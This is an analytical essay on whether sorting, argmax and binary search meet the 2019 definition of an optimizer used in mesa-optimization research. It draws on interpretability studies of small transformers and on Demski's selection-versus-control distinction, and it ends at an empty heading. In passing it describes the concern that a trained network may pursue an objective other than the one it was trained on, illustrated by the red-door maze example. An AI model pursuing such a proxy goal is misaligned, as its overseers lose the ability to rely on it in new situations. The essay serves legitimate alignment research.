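# Do sorting, argmax and binary search count as search?

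## What are these algorithms, and why ask whether they search?

Sorting a list, picking out its largest item and finding an entry in an ordered table are among the first procedures computer science students learn. Each is short and fixed, and always halts with the right answer. Programmers rarely ask whether these procedures "search" in any deep sense, because the answer doesn't affect ordinary programming. The question does matter in AI safety research. An influential definition from 2019 calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options for those that score well on an objective it represents, and researchers worry about trained AI systems that turn out to be optimizers. The three procedures seem to fit that definition's wording, yet few people want to call them optimizers.

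### The three procedures

The scan for the largest item is the simplest. Computer scientists often call it argmax, although strictly the argmax is the highest-scoring option, not the procedure that finds it. Given the numbers 3, 9, 4 and 7, the scan starts with 3 as the largest so far. It compares 3 with 9 and keeps 9, then compares 9 with 4 and 9 with 7 and keeps 9 both times. That makes three comparisons for four numbers, and n − 1 for a list of n. No method that relies on comparisons can use fewer, because every number except the largest must turn out smaller in at least one comparison before it can be ruled out, and each comparison has only one smaller number.

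Binary search finds a given target in a list that is already in order. Suppose the list is 2, 5, 8, 12, 16, 23, 38 and the target is 16. The procedure first probes the middle item, 12. Since 16 is larger, it drops the 12 and everything before it, then probes the middle of what remains, 23. Since 16 is smaller, only one item is left, and the third probe finds the 16 there. Of the seven items, one takes one probe to find, two take two and four take three, an average of about 2.4. A target missing from the list, such as 17, also takes three probes, after which no items remain and the procedure reports failure. Each extra probe roughly doubles the length of list the procedure can handle, so 20 probes are enough for a million items.

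Sorting puts the whole list in order. Four different numbers can stand in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and a sorting procedure has to arrive at the right one. Selection sort scans the four numbers for the smallest and puts it first, then does the same with the remaining three and then with the last two. This takes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 comparisons. Merge sort takes five on the list 7, 2, 9, 4. It sorts each half with one comparison, which yields 2, 7 and 4, 9. It then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front numbers and taking the smaller. The merge takes three comparisons (2 with 4, 7 with 4, and 7 with 9), and the 9 goes last because nothing else is left.

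No method that sorts by comparing items can guarantee to sort four numbers in fewer than five comparisons. Each comparison of two different numbers has two possible results, so four comparisons can distinguish at most 16 cases, but four different numbers can be arranged in 24 orders. Five comparisons can distinguish up to 32. For n items, the same argument gives a lower bound of log₂(n!) comparisons, rounded up. This bound can't always be achieved. For 12 items it is 29, but the best possible procedure needs 30.

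### The 2019 definition

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The elements can be possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or something similar. (The paper's glossary requires only an "internally-represented" objective function.) Planning algorithms qualify, since they look through possible plans for good ones. So do the learning algorithms that train neural networks, since they look through possible settings of the network's parameters. A bottle cap keeps water in but does not qualify, because the person who designed it did all the searching.

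Hubinger and colleagues wanted the definition because of how developers make modern AI systems. Developers choose a training objective and use a learning algorithm to adjust a network until it scores well, rather than writing the network's behaviour line by line. If the resulting network itself runs a search, there are two optimizers, each with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek prefix that they translate as "below", and nothing guarantees that its objective matches the one it was trained on. They imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will do equally well there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the second agent may navigate just as skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

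Developers cannot tell from behaviour during training which of the two agents they have. They also cannot tell whether a network searches or reaches the same outputs through rules of thumb, though the two kinds of network may act very differently in new situations. Evan Hubinger gave this as a reason for defining optimizers by their internal workings in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research. He also explained that search is a concern because when a model looks over a large space and selects by a criterion, that criterion "has become an objective of sorts", and the people who rely on the model need it to be one they like. The word "large" is not in the definition of an optimizer.

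The sort routine in any programming language's standard library fits the definition. Given four numbers, the routine has 24 possible outputs. Its code contains a rule for which of two numbers comes first, and it returns the one order that obeys the rule throughout. Argmax and binary search fit the definition in the same way.

| Procedure | Options | What makes an option the right one | Steps in the worst case |
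|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of 4 numbers | the 4 numbers | it is the largest | 3 comparisons |
| Binary search of 7 items | the 7 positions | it holds the target | 3 probes |
| Merge sort of 4 numbers | the 24 orders | no number is smaller than the one before it | 5 comparisons |

If picking the largest of a few internal numbers counts as search, then any trained network that does it is a mesa-optimizer, and mesa-optimizers are everywhere and mostly harmless. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers do not, in general, perform optimization, yet a typical classifier finishes by reporting the label with the highest score, which is an argmax. Either their definition of an optimizer is broader than they intended, or some word in it has a narrower meaning than it appears to.

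The authors offer their definition while acknowledging that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer. In a footnote, they say their approach assumes that a system that searches has enough structure for one to expect a coherent objective from it. They call this assumption reasonable, but add that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. If a library sort counts as search, that is a reason to doubt that search is sufficient, because the sort has no objective that anyone need fear.

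### Two uses of the word "search"

The word "search" is part of the trouble. Binary search has it in its name, and algorithms textbooks devote long chapters to searching. Knuth (1998) opens the "Searching" chapter of *The Art of Computer Programming* by remarking that it might have had the grander title "Storage and Retrieval of Information", or might simply have been called "Table Look-Up". Such chapters deal with how to quickly retrieve a record already stored in the computer's memory.

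In artificial intelligence, "search" refers to a different activity. A stock example is the 8-puzzle, a square frame with eight numbered tiles and one gap, in which the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. A program that solves it looks for a sequence of moves, which it has to build because the sequence isn't stored anywhere.

Melanie Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996) separates three overlapping meanings of "search": search for stored data, such as binary search; search for paths to goals, as in the 8-puzzle; and search for solutions. The third is the most general and includes path-finding, because a list of moves is itself a possible solution. Mitchell sees a "big difference" between retrieving stored data and the other two. In retrieval, the whole collection is in memory before the work begins. In the other two, the program creates candidates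 as it goes, and the aim is to find a good one after examining a small fraction of the possibilities. There is usually no alternative. One of Mitchell's examples is designing a protein, a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds. There are more than 10¹³⁰ possible chains of length 100 alone, far too many to store in any memory.

On this account binary search belongs with retrieval, and so does the scan for the largest item, which runs through a list already in memory. Sorting is harder to place. Only the four numbers are in memory, and merge sort never writes out their 24 possible orders to compare them. *Searching State Space*, a set of lecture notes from Temple University, ranks AI search methods and sorting on one scale, by how much information the program has when it selects its next step. Blind search has only the layout of the possibilities, while heuristic search has hints, some of which may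 be wrong. At the fully informed end are procedures designed for one specific problem, such as sorting, and according to the notes these need no "search".

Hubinger and colleagues clearly mean "search" in the AI sense. Their examples are planning, training neural networks, and the tree search that programs use to play chess and Go. These examples don't by themselves show that binary search is a search in name only.

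Whether the options are already in memory is a fact about the problem, and it need not show in the steps of the procedure. Binary search can find which whole number from 1 to 7 has the square 25. It tries 4, whose square is 16, which is too small, then 6, whose square is 36, which is too large, and then 5, which is correct. It probed the same three positions in the list of seven numbers above, in the same order and for the same reasons. But here the program works out each square when it needs it instead of looking it up in a table, which is much closer to what Mitchell describes as creating candidates along the way. So the distinction between retrieval and problem-solving separates uses of an algorithm more cleanly than it separates algorithms, but the 2019 definition is about which algorithm a system runs.

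### Degenerate cases

Another reply is that a sort meets the definition, but only in the way that a flat triangle is a triangle. Mathematicians call this a degenerate case, a limiting case that satisfies a definition but lacks what makes the usual cases interesting. If two rods, 3 and 4 units long, are joined by a hinge, the distance between their free ends is the third side of a triangle. When that distance is 5, the triangle has an area of 6. Opening the hinge until the distance is 6.9 shrinks the area to about 2. At a distance of 7, the rods lie in a straight line and the area is zero. The figure still has three corners and three sides, and its angles (0, 0 and 180 degrees) still add up to 180.

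Whether the flat figure is a triangle depends on the definition. It counts if any two sides together must be at least as long as the third, but not if they must be strictly longer. The two definitions agree about every ordinary triangle, so considering those doesn't help us choose, and mathematicians use whichever definition is convenient. Someone who wants any three points to form a triangle will include the flat figure, while someone who wants every triangle to have a positive area will exclude it.

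Sorting leaves the same choice open. We can count the library routine as a trivial optimizer and apply the worries about mesa-optimizers only to non-trivial ones, or we can write an exclusion into the definition. Either way, we need a property that separates the trivial cases from the rest, as area does for triangles by falling to exactly zero when the figure is flat. It is not obvious that optimizers have such a property. Without one, an exclusion is only a list of exceptions, which doesn't help a researcher who finds an unfamiliar procedure inside a trained network and has to decide whether to worry about it.

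Whether a procedure counts as search might depend on whether it tries out options before settling on one, whether it can pursue a different objective after a small change, whether it works on more than one kind of problem, how many options it chooses among, and whether it recovers from a disturbance.

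## Do they meet the original definition of an optimizer?

Setting aside for now what counts as searching, the 2019 definition requires three things of a system: a selection procedure that runs inside it, a space of options to select from, and an objective that it explicitly represents. The scan, binary search and sorting all have the first two, though it is unclear what the options are for sorting. Whether they have the third depends on what "represents" means.

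### Tables, caps and planners

Hubinger and colleagues judge whether a system is an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, not by its outputs. For example, a table could store the sorted version of each of the 5,040 lists of four different whole numbers from 1 to 10. Merge sort gives the same outputs on those lists, but the table is not an optimizer, since Hubinger and colleagues say that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer. Merge sort computes its answer when it receives the list, so it passes this part of the test.

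However, a program has to find the right row of the table, and binary search is a standard way to do it. If binary search made a system an optimizer, many tabular models would be optimizers after all. Hubinger and colleagues probably didn't mean binary search to count.

The bottle cap fails because its designer did the optimizing beforehand. A sorting routine differs because nobody chose its output in advance. Computer scientists found the sorting method long ago, but they never saw the list 7, 2, 9, 4 or chose 2, 4, 7, 9 as the result. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization by how many times a procedure halves the space of possibilities, and they note that this work can happen during training or when the trained system runs. A cap does none of this work in use. Sorting four numbers cuts 24 possible orders down to one, which takes between four and five halvings, and the routine does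 them all at run time.

In that respect, sorting is closer to a planner than to a bottle cap, but responding to the input can't be enough to make something an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues say that simple rules are sufficient for perfect tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce a mesa-optimizer for that game. A player following rules like "take the centre if it is free" responds to every board without comparing the free squares to see which is best. A sort does compare items as it runs, but unlike a planner, it doesn't predict what will happen if it picks one option over another.

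On AXRP, Daniel Filan objected to Hubinger's case for defining optimizers by their internals. He argued that training selects networks mostly for their behaviour, and researchers can say little about what goes on inside them, so a behavioural definition should be easier to use. Hubinger agreed with both points but replied that, among networks that behave equally well in training, the training process's inductive biases determine which one is selected. These biases are built-in leanings towards some internal designs over others, such as simple ones. To estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer, a researcher therefore has to know what an optimizer looks like inside and how simple it is. On that argument, it matters a good deal whether a scan for the largest item counts as an optimizer, because few procedures are simpler.

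### The options depend on the description

A sort of four different numbers has 24 possible outputs, one for each order. The natural objective is to minimize the number of pairs in the wrong order. The list 7, 2, 9, 4 has three such pairs (7 before 2, 7 before 4, and 9 before 4), and only 2, 4, 7, 9 has none. But merge sort never counts these pairs or scores a whole order in any other way.

Selection sort can also be described as a series of choices, first among four numbers, then three, then two. Both descriptions cover the same number of possible results, since 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. In the second, however, the options are single numbers, and the code contains a rule for preferring one to another. Merge sort can be broken down even further, with each comparison treated as a choice between two numbers.

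So a description of sorting that better fits the clause about options fits the clause about the objective less well, and vice versa. If sorting is a choice among whole orders, it has more than 3.6 million options for ten items, but the code does not represent the objective. If it is a series of comparisons, the code does contain a rule, but the rule chooses between only two options at a time. Any program that contains "if x is less than y" would then qualify as an optimizer almost as well as sorting does.

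The definition doesn't settle which description to use. Its list of possible options starts with "possible outputs", which favours describing sorting as a choice among whole orders. The choice of description is easier for the scan and binary search, because each returns a single item or position. But the scan can also be described as repeatedly choosing between the largest number so far and the next one, and binary search as repeatedly choosing which half of the list to keep.

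### Is "less than" an objective or an instruction?

Suppose the options are the items being sorted. The rule that smaller items come first is in the sorting routine's code, but it is less clear that the routine represents that rule. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986), a philosophical paper about what computer programs can be said to know, distinguishes between representing a rule and merely executing it.

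The philosopher Daniel Dennett tells of a chess programmer who says that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early", though nothing in that program states this. Cummins starts from this anecdote and imagines a chess program that does contain an instruction to bring the queen out early. While it runs, this program stores the positions of the pieces and can use them to work out a move. It doesn't store the queen instruction in that way but just executes it, and Cummins says that the program represents the rule only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled, then stretch". The instruction may also be in a file on a disk, but there it is data for the software that runs the chess program, not for the chess program itself.

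A sort with a built-in "less than" is in the same position. While it runs, its memory holds the numbers and a few counters, but no statement that smaller numbers should come first. Merge sort also doesn't record that the two halves are already in order when it starts to merge them. It reaches that step only when they are. Cummins calls this kind of information "control-implicit", and it is common in ordinary programs.

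Binary search fits the definition better. Its target is a value in memory that it checks at every probe, and that value determines which item is correct. We can write its objective as 1 if the item equals the target and 0 otherwise. Two scores are enough, because the objective in Hubinger and colleagues' maze example is also 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The target is stored as data, although the rule for which half to drop is still only an instruction.

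This leaves two ways to read the clause. On a lenient reading, a system represents an objective if some identifiable part of it applies that objective. The comparison in a sort qualifies, since changing "less than" to "greater than" reverses the output without changing the rest of the routine. The glossary's looser wording, "internally-represented", fits this reading more easily. But the clause then excludes almost nothing, because any procedure that selects among options by a criterion must have some part that applies the criterion. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, later wrote a post called *Two senses of “optimizer”*, where a commenter similarly said that every search procedure has an objective. If so, the clause adds little to the word "search".

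On a strict reading, an optimizer has to store its objective as data that it consults. This excludes the scan and the ordinary sort, but it also excludes much that the definition is supposed to cover. The definition's examples of optimizers include learning algorithms, and programmers commonly write the training objective into the code as a function. A chess program may examine millions of positions with the rule for checkmate written as instructions. It would be odd if such programs were not optimizers, but a library sort became one when a programmer passed it the comparator as an input.

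A compromise is to treat explicitness as a matter of degree. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998), an article in the journal *Minds and Machines*, proposes this for information in general. A built-in comparison would then be less explicit than a stored target. That seems right, but the definition would need a threshold of explicitness, and it doesn't have one.

Humans are also a problem for the strict reading. Hubinger and colleagues count human brains as mesa-optimizers produced by evolution, and they write of an objective function stored in the brain. Critics have objected that presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective that people then maximize. Skalse's post helps explain why humans seem such clear cases anyway. It distinguishes systems that solve a computational optimization problem, such as linear programming software, from systems that push their environment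 in a particular direction, as people do. A sort is at best an optimizer in the first sense, while a person is plainly one in the second. The strict reading is therefore wrong about both cases, since it includes binary search and may exclude people.

| System | Selects at run time? | Option space | Objective, lenient reading | Objective, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for the largest | yes | the items | yes | no |
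| Binary search | yes | the positions | yes | yes, the target |
| Sort with a built-in "less than" | yes | whole orders, or items one choice at a time | only for choices among items | no |
| Table of stored answers | no, apart from finding the row | none | no | no |
| Bottle cap | no | none | no | no |

I would not put much weight on the strict column, given what else it excludes.

### What trained networks contain

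A trained neural network lacks the division between instructions and data that is usually easy to see in a conventional program. Training fixes its weights, and the network then computes other numbers, called activations, from each input. The definition is meant for trained networks, so it helps to look at some that perform these tasks.

In an early case, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks from different random starting points to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The networks were transformers, the type behind today's language models, with only one attention layer each. Transformers rely on attention, which gives each item in the input a share of the weight and mixes the items' contents in those proportions.

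Gross and colleagues found the same mechanism in all of them. Larger numbers get more attention, and the network copies the number with the most attention to its output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, regardless of which number is in the last position, where the network produces its answer. On the list 3, 9, 4, 7, the 9 gets about 92% of the attention, the 7 about 8%, and the others almost none. Even in the hardest case, where the other three numbers are all one below the largest, the largest narrowly outweighs them combined, with 3.4 units of attention against their 3.

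The evidence for this account is strong but incomplete. When the researchers removed the part of the attention that depends on the order of the list, accuracy hardly changed. They also used their understanding of the networks to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Running a network on all 16.8 million possible lists gives its exact accuracy. A proof that used some facts about the mechanism took about four million times fewer operations and guaranteed 95% accuracy. Proofs that relied more on the mechanism were even shorter but guaranteed about 70% at most, because the weights contain small irregularities that are not part of the account.

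On the lenient reading, such a network has an objective. It gives every number from 0 to 63 a score that rises with the number, and it selects by that score. The score is located in a single component of the attention weights, which is hundreds of times larger than the next. But the score is as fixed as the "less than" in an ordinary sort, and no activation represents the aim of finding the largest number. It seems fair to call the score a criterion, but "objective" suggests something that the network could also pursue by other means, and nothing in the mechanism supports that.

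Researchers can't always understand even tiny networks this well. *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, includes one with 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It reads the numbers one at a time, and two of its 16 neurons track the largest so far, much as a scan does. After it reads a 3 and then a 9, one neuron holds roughly 3, the old maximum, and the other roughly 6, the increase. ARC worked out similar roles for three more neurons but does not fully understand the network. A definition that depends on what a system represents internally is hard to apply if researchers can't fully understand a network this small.

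Networks that sort make a series of choices among items. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) studied transformers with one attention layer that write out a sorted list of ten numbers one by one. At each step, the number just written directs attention to the next larger number in the unsorted list, and the network copies it, which is close to selection sort. The criterion is a little less fixed than in the networks that find a maximum, since "the smallest number above 5" becomes "the smallest number above 8" as the output grows. The weights supply "the smallest number above", while the 5 or the 8 is an activation, rather like the target in binary search.

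The most recent work gives some support to Hubinger's case for examining a system's internals. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with two attention layers to sort 16 numbers. All the networks they compared sorted lists of that length perfectly, but some depended on the second attention layer while others did not use it. The networks that used both layers also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly. Those that used only one did not, and they also failed on lists of consecutive numbers, which are rare at length 16 but become more likely as lists grow. A small change in the starting weights of one layer could push every network towards one method or the other.

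In the networks that use both layers, Gatmiry and colleagues found evidence that the first layer passes on an upper bound for the next number. The second layer attends mainly to numbers between the current number and that bound, instead of to the whole list. For typical gaps between numbers, the second layer attends most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first. The network represents this bound at run time, but the bound is not an objective. It narrows down where the answer lies, as the boundaries in binary search do, but does not determine what makes a number the right answer.

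So the networks behaved identically in training but differed in a way that mattered later, as Hubinger argued could happen. They differed in how well they sort, though, not in their objectives. The more elaborate mechanism doesn't always do better, either. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the minimum of a list, the networks that relied on one attention layer handled longer lists better.

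An objective may be more likely to appear when training rewards only the finished result. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained 475 small transformers by trial and error to sort six or eight items by swapping neighbours. A swap that completed the sort earned a reward of 1, and any other swap earned a penalty of 0.001. In the accurate networks, the attention values roughly reproduced the correct order of the items, and about 76% of the time the chosen swap was the one where neighbouring attention values differed most. The network therefore has a ranking of items and a rule for picking a swap, but neither represents a sorted list, which is the only result that training rewarded.

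Looking up an item is different because the target has to be supplied as an input. In *Discovering Data Structures*, Salemohamed, Charlin and colleagues (2024) trained one network to arrange a set of numbers and a second to find the number nearest to a query with only a few lookups. The first network was not explicitly trained to sort, but it learned to rank the numbers so that about 99.5% ended up in their sorted positions. When the query gave no information about where the nearest number was, the second network learned something close to binary search. With evenly spread data, it did better than binary search by starting near the query's likely position. As in the other networks, the criterion, here nearness to the query, is in the weights, but the query itself is data that the network uses at each lookup.

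The best candidate for an explicitly represented criterion comes from a full-sized language model. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B lists of objects followed by questions such as which one is a fruit. They found a small set of attention heads that encode the question as a vector meaning "is this a fruit?" They then copied these vectors into the model while it was answering a different question about a different list, such as which item is a vehicle. The model picked the item that fitted the copied question in 86% of cases. Copying vectors from the same heads worked about as well for picking out people by profession (84%), less well for nationality (50%), and almost never for rhymes (4%).

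These vectors meet even the strict reading. The model makes them at run time, they are separate from the list, and they still work when researchers move them to another list. They are the strongest candidates for an objective in a network that picks items from a list, although "find the fruit" is the user's aim for one question and not a lasting aim of the model. The model doesn't always rely on such vectors. When the question came before the list, copying them had much less effect. The model instead relied more on marking each item as a match or not while reading it, so much of the selecting was done before it had to answer. Whether the model keeps its criterion separate from the options can therefore depend on the order of the prompt.

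## Must a search try out candidates?

The 2019 definition requires an optimizer to search as well as to represent an objective. On the plainest reading, a system searches if it tries out several options and keeps the best. A chess program that compares thousands of moves is then searching, but a thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees is not. This reading more or less excludes merge sort, but it includes argmax, which scans for the largest item.

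### Selection and control

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski developed this idea in *Selection vs Control* (2019), which responds to Hubinger and colleagues and splits optimization into two clusters, selection and control. A selection process can construct any member of the option space, get direct feedback on how good it is, and try another. Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. A control process follows a single path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer with whatever partial feedback its sensors provide on the way, because it can't fly several routes and then return the best one.

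The scan has every feature of selection, so it is not a borderline case. It can examine any number in the list, its comparisons are always correct, looking at the 9 doesn't change the 7, and only the number it returns matters. Demski describes this situation as one end of a scale, where evaluation takes so few resources that a process can check every option and output the maximum. Pure control is at the other end, where evaluation takes so many resources that a process can't compare options at all and has to produce a single option and try to make it good.

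Demski's most basic example of selection is a filter, which accepts some items and rejects others. For example, a filter that keeps every number above 5 reduces 3, 9, 4, 7 to 9 and 7. A filter is a weak form of selection because it makes only one pass, while natural selection repeats the process on new variants. Mitchell lists four steps that general methods of searching for solutions share: generating initial candidates, evaluating them, deciding which to keep, and producing variants of the survivors.

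An example from Mitchell shows how much the extra step adds. The candidates are strings of eight 0s and 1s, and a string's score is the number of 1s in it. Four starting strings score 2, 6, 1 and 3. A scan can only return one of these four, so it returns the string that scores 6. A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates the better strings, producing a second generation that scores 3, 5, 1 and 5. It has lost the best string, but the average has risen from 3 to 3.5, and further generations will eventually produce a string of eight 1s, which was not in the original set.

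This difference concerns how powerful a process is, and it should not be a condition for searching. A thief who tries all 1,000 combinations of a lock in order, without favoring the more promising ones, is plainly searching for the right one.

Binary search has features of both clusters. Like a selection process, it can probe any position, but it makes few probes, so their placement matters a lot. Demski points out that any clever search algorithm works partly like a controller. Each evaluation uses processing time that the algorithm can't recover, so it has to choose the next option well the first time. Binary search makes this choice with the rule "go to the middle", which accounts for most of its efficiency.

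A commenter on *Selection vs Control* who had co-written the 2019 paper endorsed the distinction and explained why the paper had concentrated on selection. The commenter argued that a process that selects will still return something that scores well on its objective when given a very unusual input, because that is how selection works, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The commenter had fairly low confidence in this argument, and merge sort is a good reason to doubt it, since it correctly sorts any list of numbers, however unusual, without comparing one complete order with another.

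### Counting candidates

A bolder version of the idea treats search as a matter of degree, so a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before returning the best one. An AI safety researcher proposed this while arguing that training is unlikely to produce networks that search, because evaluating many candidates uses computation that a network could use for better rules of thumb. The researcher's central examples of search were gradient descent, which developers use to train neural networks, and A*, a standard algorithm for finding paths, and the central counterexample was a thermostat.

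The table applies this measure to lists of 1,000 items.

| Procedure | Options | Candidates constructed or examined | Work in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 1,000 numbers | 1,000 | 999 comparisons |
| Binary search | 1,000 positions | at most 10 | 10 probes |
| Merge sort | about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ orders | 1 | 8,977 comparisons |

By this measure, the simplest procedure is the most search-like. Merge sort does the most work and has by far the most options, but it gets the lowest possible count because the only complete order it constructs is the one it returns. The measure also gives more efficient programs lower scores. If a programmer notices that a list is already in order and replaces a scan with binary search, the program finds the same item but scores up to 100 times lower. The most search-like way to sort would be something like bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens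 to be in order.

Merge sort rules out the other orders many at a time. Before it sorts 7, 2, 9, 4, any of 24 orders could be the right one. Comparing 7 with 2 eliminates 12 of them, and comparing 9 with 4 eliminates 6 more. The three comparisons of the merge then cut the remaining 6 to 3, then 2, then 1. Binary search similarly narrows seven positions to three and then to one. Both procedures are fast because they reject most of their options without examining them, and a count of the candidates they examine leaves out those rejections.

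The number of candidates tried is also a poor measure for procedures that everyone agrees are searches. Mitchell describes how the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a genetic algorithm to find strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate. Each strategy was a string of 70 binary digits, so about 10²¹ were possible. A run tested 20 strategies in each of 50 generations, 1,000 in all, and often found some that scored substantially higher against a fixed set of opponents than the winner of Axelrod's earlier tournaments. Judged by the number of candidates, a scan of a million numbers would be 1,000 times more search-like than this. The fraction of options examined also ranks the scan higher, since the scan examines all of them and the genetic algorithm about one in 10¹⁸.

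Human thinking also scores low on this measure. In the 1970s, some chess programs explored a million branches or more before a move, while grandmasters, who were much better players, seldom explored more than 100. The researcher who proposed the measure accepted this result. On this view, human reasoning is "not very search-like" because people typically evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. This position is coherent but fits poorly with the 2019 paper, which counts human brains as mesa-optimizers.

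The same researcher also gave a looser version, in which a process counts if it behaves as if it were going through many solutions, especially in situations unlike those it was trained on. Merge sort qualifies, because for every list it returns the order that a procedure would find by trying every possible order. But every other correct sorting method also qualifies, including a table that stores the answer for each possible list. The looser version gives up the 2019 paper's principle that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not its outputs.

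### Computing an answer without alternatives

Gauss–Jordan elimination, a textbook method for solving several linear equations at once, is a harder case than sorting because its results can be solutions to optimization problems. Given x + y = 5 and 2x − y = 1, it subtracts twice the first equation from the second. This leaves −3y = −9, so y is 3, and putting that into the first equation gives x = 2. It never tries a value to see how well it fits. A program that tried every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 9 would have 100 candidates to test.

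Two researchers disagreed about whether a search must evaluate candidates. The first had proposed counting candidates, while the second defined search by what it achieves, as a process that takes in any problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. The second researcher argued that evaluating possible actions one at a time is only the brute-force way to search, and a wildly inefficient one, and that even gradient descent does almost none of its work that way because it uses slopes to choose a direction. The first researcher answered that this definition describes optimization in general, of which search is only a part. The definition would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, and the first researcher thought it "quite strange" to call that a search algorithm, since it computes the answer without evaluating any possibilities. To avoid confusion, the first researcher then adopted Demski's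 word "selection". The second replied that search and optimization, in a narrow sense of the word, are roughly synonyms.

The exchange was therefore partly about words, but the first researcher also made a deeper point to another commenter, that a perfectly efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action and would then simply be optimal control. For example, suppose the task is to find the x that minimizes (x − 3)². Gradient descent repeatedly multiplies the slope, 2(x − 3), by a step size and subtracts the result from x. Starting at 0 with a step size of 0.25, it visits 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on, halving its distance from 3 each time. With a step size of 0.5, it reaches exactly 3 in one step.

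Both runs use the same rule and the same objective, and differ only in that the second has a better setting. Yet the first is much more of a search if we count candidates. If the concern is that a system may pursue the wrong objective, it is hard to see why better tuning should remove the danger.

One commenter on *Selection vs Control* pointed out that a program can minimize a function with a single valley by working out a formula for its slope and solving for the point where the slope is zero, so not every optimizer works by repeated trials. Another argued that people search only when they don't know how to calculate the answer. To heat a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit, for example, no pattern of switching the heater on and off will beat leaving it on until the water is warm enough, so there is no need to try out different patterns. Demski replied that search is often most useful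 when the situation is well understood. The rules of chess are completely known and nothing is hidden or random, but chess programs still have to look through moves. Sorting also has fully known rules, but computer scientists happen to have found a direct method for it.

An older tradition in AI would count even direct methods as search. Researchers in the 1970s described problem-solving as generating structures and modifying them until one passes a test, and they applied this to school algebra. To solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 9, a program subtracts 2x from both sides, subtracts 3, then divides by 3 to get x = 2. They treated each rewritten equation as a step in a search tree, but admitted that the example was unusual because the tree never branches and no step is a mistake. By that definition, a sort that repeatedly swaps items in a list is also a search. But so is long division, and if "search"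 covers every step-by-step calculation, we can't use the term to identify the ones to worry about.

### One proposal or several

One could ask whether there is more than one candidate, rather than count them. A scheme that does this divides a decision into proposing candidates, promoting some over others by a criterion, and acting on the result. When there is exactly one candidate, the second step is unnecessary. In this scheme, such a process is a "reaction", a degenerate case of deliberation. A rock is a reaction in this sense, because the only candidate is to do what a rock would do.

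Here the degenerate case has an exact boundary, like the flat triangle whose area is zero. Argmax over a one-item list is degenerate because it returns the item without any comparison, but argmax over two or more items is not, so this boundary doesn't exclude the scan. The scan never calculates a score, but the scheme explicitly allows promotion to work by comparing candidates with one another, as sorting does.

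Whether merge sort counts as search depends on what the candidates are. Each time it compares the front numbers of two halves, it picks one of two candidates for the next place, so that step counts as search. If the candidates are whole orders, merge sort proposes only one, so it is a reaction.

Whether gradient descent counts as search depends on whether candidates are counted over a whole run or at each step. For the researcher who counts candidates, it is a central example of search, because a run may visit millions of points. Under the three-part scheme, one step of gradient descent is a reaction, because it proposes one change and makes it. Natural selection counts as proper deliberation, although it uses far more resources to achieve comparable results. The scheme's author attributes the difference to the quality of the proposals, since following the slope produces such good ones that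 there is little need to compare them with others. The same applies to binary search, which examines several positions over a whole run but proposes only one at each step.

A system can also easily be redescribed so that it meets a threshold of two candidates. Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, points out that even a thermostat could be said to choose between "up" and "down". Hudson is looking for a definition that would help researchers find search inside neural networks, and uses binary search as one of three example methods. The others are stochastic gradient descent, which keeps modifying a single option, and "babble and prune", which generates options at random and uses the best ones to guide the next batch.

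Because these methods have so little in common, Hudson breaks search down into ten possible substeps, including generating, eliminating, evaluating, comparing, modifying, rearranging and selecting options. The scan compares, eliminates and selects, while sorting compares and rearranges. The list also includes "splitting" and "merging", but these mean replacing a set of options with a larger or smaller set that has the same properties, which is not what merge sort does with its halves. The resulting definition covers any process that starts with some sets of options, repeatedly uses them to generate new sets, and ends by choosing a single action. The options can be actions, outcomes or points in between. Binary search fits this definition easily, and the scan fits if we treat the numbers it hasn't ruled out as the current set.

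Hudson considers this definition too broad to help someone examining a network, and suggests looking for individual substeps instead. Substeps such as evaluating have tighter definitions than search does, and Hudson thinks finding them would be strong evidence of search. The small networks that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest of four numbers cast doubt on this, because their attention weights compare the numbers and select one. Either those networks search, in which case finding a search is little reason for concern, or comparing and selecting are weaker evidence than Hudson hopes.

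### Not knowing where the goal is

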